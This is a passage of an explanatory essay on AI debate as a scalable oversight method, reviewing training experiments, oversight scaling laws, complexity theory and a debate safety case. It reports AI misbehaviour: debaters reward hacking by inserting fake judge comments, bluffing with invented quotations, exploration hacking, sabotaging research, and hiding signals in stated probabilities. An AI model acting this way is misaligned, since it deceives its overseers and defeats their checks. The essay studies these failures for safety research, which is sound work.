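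Carro and colleagues got mixed results from model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. Neither change is strong evidence by itself, because the team ran more than 40 experiments with models and a few would look significant by chance.

Judges can also respond to factors the theory leaves out. Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at once because earlier work had found that judges favour whoever speaks second. The honest player in the MNIST game also won more often when moving second (90.4 per cent of the time) than when moving first (87.4 per cent). *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when debating subjective questions, which have no correct answer, models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If this carries over to factual questions, a model that usually believes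 the truth would have an advantage when defending it. Training a model to win from either side could remove that advantage.

### Debaters trained to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training responds to the difference between the reward a debater gets for being honest and the reward it gets for deceiving the judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring this difference directly instead of the judge's accuracy. The most informative training experiment so far measures something close to it by testing whether a model that learns to win debates also learns to give correct answers.

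Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. In each debate, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. The Gemini model learns both roles, and the judge stays fixed. They compared this with training Alice alone, and used the answer key only to measure the results.

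Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. Her solutions began to include comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions had such comments, and by 60 per cent of the way through, almost all did.

With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with Bob and 72.6 per cent without him, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the answer key. The stability matters more than the small two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

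This is the best evidence that debate can beat a single adviser under the pressure of training, but the need to limit the length of critiques seriously qualifies it. In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier problems, Bob also learned to exploit the judge, winning with spurious objections, although Alice's accuracy still improved.

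Even with the limits, Bob didn't become honest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, and he often quibbled about the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He made slow progress, although he learned to recognise correct solutions well when that was his only task. Convincing this judge of the truth was much harder than knowing it. The theory doesn't include that difficulty, because its judges respond correctly to a correct demonstration.

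In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and calculated what would happen if each player picked the most successful of several candidates. Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the chosen solutions, but choosing better critiques added no significant improvement.

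This last result casts some doubt on the view that the benefit comes from competition. It also seems to conflict with the preliminary finding of Kenton and colleagues that a critic who doesn't learn along with Alice helps little or not at all. Both findings may hold, since picking the best of ten candidates applies much less pressure than a long training run, and a fixed critic may be enough until Alice learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

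Of these experiments, only Guan and Hou's tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's sub-claims. They used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, Alice barely changed during training, and her sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they should have supported. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and not merely to scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because models this small may be unable to break an argument into sub-claims. Neither player learned to play well, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when both do.

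### Do extra rounds help?

By Theorem 1, debate with a fixed number of moves can decide problems only up to a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists believe that each additional move extends this range, but the experiments measure the effect of additional moves only in very short debates.

| Experiment | Questions | Effect of extra turns |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Stories, human judges | No significant benefit from one turn or two |
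| Elasky and colleagues | Programming and logic | Same verdict in 94–99% of cases where debate helped |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Mathematics | No benefit from a rebuttal |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Mathematics | Higher accuracy with a rebuttal |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programming and visual puzzles | Higher accuracy with a rebuttal |
| Arcadia Alignment | Proofs in Lean | Lower accuracy with a rebuttal |

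The null results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because the theory itself doesn't call for a long debate on many of these questions. For example, "this program works on every input" contains a single "for all". If the claim is false, Bob can usually refute it in one move by naming an input on which the program fails. Testing whether more rounds let a judge decide harder questions would require questions that one objection can't settle, such as who wins from a given position in Hex.

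The experiment with a weakened judge comes closest to what the theory predicts. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge was least accurate without Bob, more accurate with his critique and most accurate when Alice could also reply. With Alice's reply, it did nearly as well as the standard judge did with a critique alone.

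The rebuttal may not have worked by narrowing the dispute, as a move in the snapshot debate does. Bob often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after the exchange, though. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative positive update.

### Reach as a gap between ratings

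Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe how far oversight reaches without using complexity classes. They model it as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Each model gets a rating in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

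With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

They then plot these ratings against a measure of general ability taken from a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that as general ability increases, a player's rating in a game is flat, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. The slope of that line shows how much a player's rating in that role increases with general ability.

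For debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' ratings to stay constant because debaters work against each other. This result supports the prediction that debate keeps working as the debaters improve. The rise in judges' ratings is harder to interpret, since more capable judges may know more of the answers. On BoolQ, another set of questions, more capable judges did hardly any better than less capable ones.

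Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines to estimate how well oversight would work in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two stages that each succeed 72 per cent of the time, for example, both succeed only 52 per cent of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of stages, they estimate these chances of success:

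| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| A wargame about an AI system trying to escape | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time in debate, whereas players who act at random almost never win the other games. Debate's 51.7 per cent is therefore close to no oversight at all, even though it is far higher than the figures for the other games. It is also an extrapolation from fitted lines, because Engels and colleagues tested only single stages.

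PSPACE describes which infinite families of questions an ideal debate can settle, and it doesn't distinguish between polynomial-time judges, even if one is rated 400 points above another. A rating gap gives a win probability for particular models on a particular set of questions, which is closer to what an overseer needs. But it doesn't identify which questions the judge will get wrong, and applying it to stronger models requires assuming that the linear trends continue.

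### What nobody has tested

Theorem 1 relates the size of the question to the number of rounds, but none of these experiments increases the two together. Most of the debates so far have had between one and three turns per side. Researchers could test the relationship with prime counting by repeatedly doubling the range, allowing one more round each time, and checking whether a judge who can't count the primes unaided keeps reaching the right answer.

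The proof relies on narrowing the debate to a single disputed point, and experiments have done little to test this either. In most of them, the judge reads the entire exchange and forms an overall impression. Anthropic chose this design for its 2023 debate research. Its researchers thought it would make the process less brittle, but accepted that some questions would then take enormous resources to resolve, and others might become impossible.

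Nobody has shown how trained models handle obfuscated arguments, which people constructed in the physics debates. Guan and Hou used shallow arguments and didn't measure obfuscation, and the critiques in the other training experiments were too short to allow much of it. The training experiments also used model judges, while the people in the recent studies judged models that hadn't been trained to win debates. We therefore don't know what debaters would learn from training on many human verdicts.

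Every accuracy figure in these studies also depends on somebody already knowing the correct answer. The judges were weaker than the debaters, but often not by much. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved 66.7 per cent of the test problems by itself, while the best debate-trained model solved 74.7 per cent. No study has yet tested debate with a judge much weaker than the debaters and a correct answer that becomes known only later.

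## Do the complexity classes show reach beyond the judge or only a necessary condition?

Researchers agree that debate reaches PSPACE under the assumptions of Theorem 1, but they disagree about what this means for supervising a real AI system.

### Four readings of the theorem

On the most ambitious reading, debate lets judges settle questions far beyond those they could settle alone. Irving and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis about optimal play, and wrote that the theoretical result corresponds to "aligned agents exponentially smarter than the judge". In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted that their judge has to read only a small number of bits, and took this as a sign that oversight can work even for complex tasks.

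More cautious readers think the theorem shows how a debate can provide evidence about a tree of arguments, objections and replies too large for anyone to read in full. The best answer to a question may depend on such a tree, which in the holiday example includes Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers and every other destination. A debate follows only one path through it. If Alice recommends Alaska, Bob counters with Bali and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Each debater picks the most favourable branch at every turn, so the end of one path is evidence about the whole tree. This evidence is conclusive if both debaters play optimally, but it may be worth little if they are weaker, just as one game between beginners is poor evidence about the best opening move in Go.

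Other researchers use the theory as a filter. Shah defended it as a check that a method at least works in ideal conditions. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* covers the questions of when a method has desirable equilibria, when theorists can prove it impossible, and how large its errors can get. Irving's heuristic that results must relativise is the same kind of filter.

Finally, some people see no clear connection between the theorem and real systems. One of them, the commenter who brought up sorting and wind turbines, thought that anyone who believed in a connection should describe it in detail.

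### From "debate = PSPACE" to "debate will work"

An argument from the theorem to the success of debate needs at least six premises.

1. For every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge makes the correct answer win under optimal play.
2. The questions people want to settle have correct answers and belong to problems in PSPACE.
3. On these questions, the person who judges behaves like the judge in premise 1.
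4. An AI system can afford to play the honest side's winning strategy.
5. Training finds that strategy or one close to it.
6. Debaters who are close to optimal are honest on the questions that matter.
7. So debate training produces systems that correctly answer questions beyond the judge's ability.

Theorem 1 supplies only premise 1, and Irving and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. They based the usefulness of debate on a different claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and considered it an empirical question whether that claim holds in each setting. The claim covers much of premises 3 and 4, because an honest debater must be able to find a refutation and the judge must accept it.

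Later theorems partly supply premise 4, but for fewer problems. In the paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call unlimited computing power a "too-strong assumption" and note that doubly-efficient debate drops it but covers a more limited class. It is more reasonable to see this as progress than as a step backwards, because a guarantee for debaters that somebody could build is better evidence for debate than a larger class that depends on impossible ones.

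Premise 5 has received much less attention. Lechner and colleagues distinguish checking that an AI system computes the right function from teaching it to do so, and they criticize debate theory for mostly ignoring the teaching. They cite two exceptions, which treat debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs and give strategies whose average play approaches an equilibrium. But the debaters in those models don't have to learn how the judge decides, and the models assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

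If NP differs from PSPACE, Theorem 1 shows that a judge can reward correct answers to some problems that the judge could neither solve nor check with a single proof. This refutes the general objection that debate can never do so, but we would still have to establish five premises before concluding that debate will work.

### The threshold of judge quality

When Irving and colleagues discussed biased judges, they wrote that the PSPACE argument indicates "some threshold of judge performance beyond which debate is practically limited only by capacity". They then asked whether people are above this threshold.

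The theorem supports something like a threshold for the judge's computing power. A judge who can't check anything is useless, but one who can evaluate a logical formula once all its variables have values is enough for debate to solve every problem in PSPACE, given a suitable translation of each problem. A more capable polynomial-time judge wouldn't extend the range, because debates with polynomial-time judges can only solve problems in PSPACE. The threshold is therefore low in the idealised setting, where the judge only has to follow simple rules without error.

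People make errors, and the theorem has no scale of judge quality. Accuracy wouldn't supply one, because accuracy alone doesn't determine who wins. The judge who is right about every number below 128 except 91 leads optimal debaters to a count of 32 primes instead of 31. If this judge also comes to believe that 2 isn't prime, the two mistakes cancel and optimal play leads to the correct count, even though the judge has become less accurate.

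This case is contrived, and fewer mistakes will usually help. But it means that a useful measure of judge performance would have to account for how the judge's mistakes combine in the arguments about a particular question. The same person might be above the threshold for arithmetic and below it for research strategy.

Even if debate is limited only by capacity, a model may need more capacity to win a debate about a question than to answer it correctly, as Irving and colleagues acknowledged. Debate would then produce weaker systems than other training methods, and developers would be less likely to use it. Irving and colleagues hoped the difference would be small, partly because looking for objections to your own view is a good way to think. But the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to recognise correct solutions far more easily than to convince the judge of them, which is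 evidence that the difference can be large.

### Is a large class even necessary?

Even if membership in PSPACE isn't sufficient for debate to work, it is necessary for a whole family of questions. No debate of the kind in Theorem 1 can settle whether an arbitrary computer program eventually stops, because no algorithm solves that problem, which puts it outside PSPACE.

Debate can be useful on many individual questions even when the family they come from is outside the complexity class that debate can decide. If a particular program stops after 40 steps, Alice can say so and the judge can run it for 40 steps to check. If it goes round a simple loop forever, she can point to the loop.

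The filter has a similar weakness. A method that fails in the ideal conditions of Theorem 1 may still work in practice, because those conditions give the dishonest debater unlimited computing power too, and some methods work only because real liars lack it. In the single-prover protocol of Chen and colleagues, for example, the prover sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of a list of answers. A prover with unlimited computing power could find a different list with the same fingerprint and switch to it later. The protocol would fail the filter, though real systems probably couldn't exploit the flaw. A proof that a method fails against unlimited opponents is therefore a reason to look for an extra assumption that would save it, and not always a reason to abandon it.

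Two methods can also reach the same class and differ greatly in practice. In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed as another way to supervise AI, a person splits a question into sub-questions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. PSPACE can be defined by games with polynomially many moves or by recursion to polynomial depth, so Irving and colleagues expected debate and amplification to have similar power in theory. But suppose a traveller who can compare any two destinations wants to find the best of 1,000. A debate needs only two moves, in which Alice names the best destination and Bob fails to name a better one. Amplification has to compare the destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for ten levels.

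A method's complexity class, however large, doesn't determine what happens to questions outside the method's reach. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and defends the admission. For example, if a debate about a board game may last only 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will take too long to settle. The debaters then play it out, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to delay. If Bob fails, Alice has justified her claim. If he has a quick win, he can play it, so Alice can't use ignorance as an excuse. UK AISI warns that where no perfect answer exists, existing theorems about prover-estimator debate give no guarantee, and the debate could output anything. An overseer might sensibly prefer a method that settles fewer questions but reliably indicates when it can't settle one.

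### Oversight as a question of cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people think too much about AI actions that no human could ever understand. He expects that an AI system will more often take many actions that a person could understand individually with enough time, but that nobody can spend that long on every one.

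One example from the discussion of his post is an AI system that submits changes to a company's code. A reviewer has to decide how good each change is and whether it introduces a security hole. If the system submits 10,000 changes a week and a careful review takes 20 hours, the company would need 5,000 full-time reviewers. If a debate could direct the reviewer to the one disputed point and cut the time to 15 minutes, 63 reviewers would be enough. This 80-fold saving could determine whether the company checks its code at all, but complexity classes don't reflect it because they leave out constant factors.

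Brown-Cohen and Irving give a similar example in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. A good lawyer could have understood any of those phrases, but would have had to study every line to be sure of finding them. An opponent who knew what Moses knew could have pointed straight to them.

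Shlegeris also expects this kind of problem to matter most because he thinks much of the risk comes from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that a company would miss even after spending its entire AI budget on examining that action. He finds it much more plausible that the company would miss the action on an ordinary budget. That budget depends partly on how many judgements a model needs during training. If more capable models learn from fewer examples, developers could spend much longer on each one.

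Irving replied, "+1 to the quantitative story", and cited doubly-efficient debate as its purest version. That protocol can replace a million human judgements with one, although its simplest form settles only problems that the judge could settle alone with enough time. Debate, then, doesn't need to reach PSPACE or even NP for Shlegeris's purposes.

He grants that his distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, where understanding a single one would use more than the whole budget. Growth rates matter again if tasks keep getting larger. Suppose careful checking takes time proportional to n², and debate makes it 80 times faster. Each doubling of n quadruples the time, so after a little more than three doublings a debate takes as long as direct checking did at the start. In cross-examination, by contrast, the judge reads only one extra bit when the computation doubles in length. To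 keep up with growing tasks, a method therefore has to cover a large class of problems and ensure that the judge's work grows slowly. Li and colleagues include both in their stated aim of solving broad classes of problems with few questions to human judgement.

### The comparison with cryptography

Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that theorems will guide the design of debate protocols as they guide the design of secure computer systems. Cryptographers typically prove that anyone who could break a system could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. Users then know they are relying on that problem being hard, and experts can concentrate on testing that one assumption.

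Debate theory already does some of this. The theorem on doubly-efficient debate makes explicit its main assumption that the honest side can write out the computation in steps that people can judge. Theory also gives reasons to prefer some protocols. For example, an obfuscated argument can win under the 2018 rules but gains nothing on average under prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving offer proofs only as evidence for choosing one training setup over another, and accept that the proofs don't guarantee how a trained system will behave.

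The comparison with encryption fails because nobody can write the honest debater's software for an open-ended question, so developers have to hope that training produces it. A programmer can write the software that encrypts a message, and it follows the protocol exactly unless it has a bug.

Cryptographers rely on hard problems to stop attackers, but in debate they usually protect the liar. For example, factoring is hard, so Bob can't find the false step in Alice's argument about RSA-2048.

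Perhaps the most serious difference is how people would discover that an assumption is false. Anyone can check a claim to have factored a large number by multiplying the factors. But if debaters find a weakness in human judgement, the judge gives a wrong verdict on a question whose answer nobody knows, and that verdict may look like any other. Developers can search for such weaknesses on questions with known answers, but they can't be sure they have found the ones that matter on harder questions.

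Cryptographers can also define exactly what a secure system must prevent, while theorists are still working out what debate should guarantee. UK AISI's open problems include how to define honesty as something weaker than correctness, so that a system could count as honest when its best guess is wrong.

### Where a theorem fits in a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues is the most detailed account of what debate would need besides a theorem. It concerns a slightly superhuman AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which returns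 the system to its starting state.

The argument has four main claims: the system has learned to play the debate game well, good play implies mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low during use, and a few errors can't cause a disaster. For research sabotage, these break down into eight smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an approximate equilibrium | A proof |
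| Training has converged | Diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look reasonable |
| It has converged to the right equilibrium | Guarantees that the system hasn't avoided high-scoring strategies |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as exploring the whole tree of arguments | A proof |
| Exploring the whole tree would mostly give true answers, even with small perturbations | Theory about the form of arguments, and trial debates with human judges |
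| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on debates |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | Analysis of how sabotage could happen |
| The system can't take that many between resets | A calculation from the error rate |

Only two of the eight require a mathematical proof, and Theorem 1 can't provide either, because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate would do better. Its existing proof relies on an exponential-time procedure to show that Bob has a suitable strategy, and UK AISI suspects that theorists can't avoid this without further assumptions.

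Suppose each of the eight claims has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is then 43 per cent. Proving the two mathematical claims would raise it to 53 per cent. The real probabilities are unknown and the claims are surely not independent, but the calculation illustrates how little a theorem can strengthen a safety case whose other claims are uncertain.

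Several of the others are very uncertain. A debater might avoid a successful strategy during training so that training doesn't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One possible test is to stop training one debater, Alice, and train her opponent, Bob, further against her. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

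Exploring the whole tree might also give wrong answers. Some truths may be available only to someone who has seen thousands of examples, and an experienced researcher's sense of which project will succeed may not break down into arguments. Alice could also define a word differently in separate branches, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this. UK AISI also expects most real arguments to be unstable, with at least one step where a mistake ruins the whole argument, such as the initial interpretation of the question. The theorems assume that everybody knows which steps these are, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

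Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong safety argument of this kind. They think such arguments could become much stronger and that developers could combine them with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings.

### Effects beyond the verdict

In Theorem 1, the judge is an algorithm that reads a debate, gives a verdict and stops. A human judge also remembers the debate and may act on other things they learned from it. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can influence what the judge remembers and later does without changing the verdict.

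Suppose a bridge is unsafe and Alice has to show this. She can choose from many pieces of true evidence, and she picks those that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody has debated. Bob can't win by disputing Alice's statements, because they are true, so the rules would have to let him challenge her selection of evidence.

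In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can also signal a hidden yes-or-no fact by slightly shifting the probabilities she states. Holland and colleagues guarantee that these shifts barely affect the verdict if they are smaller than about 1/(2,400K), where K measures how much small errors add up. With K = 1, the limit is about 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. The information signalled grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, so signalling most of one bit with shifts this small could take on the order of six million rounds (2,400²).

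This channel is therefore very slow when Alice makes only tiny shifts. Choosing evidence in ordinary language can be much faster, because one well-chosen sentence about maintenance can convey the same bit.

UK AISI calls a related difficulty exploitable search. If a task has many equally good solutions, a system can keep choosing those that serve some other purpose, such as code that works perfectly but will be easier to attack later. One idea is to narrow the system's choice by accepting only solutions whose cryptographic hash has a certain value, but the system could reword its preferred solution until the hash matched.

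Debate offers some protection against manipulation. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to penalise misleading behaviour whenever the other debater exposes it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. They also proposed keeping statements short, so that a debater would need several turns to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, and the opponent could warn the judge. Both remedies depend on an opponent who notices the manipulation and gains by reporting it. They also require judges to decide what counts as misleading, a much broader task than deciding whether the bridge is unsafe.
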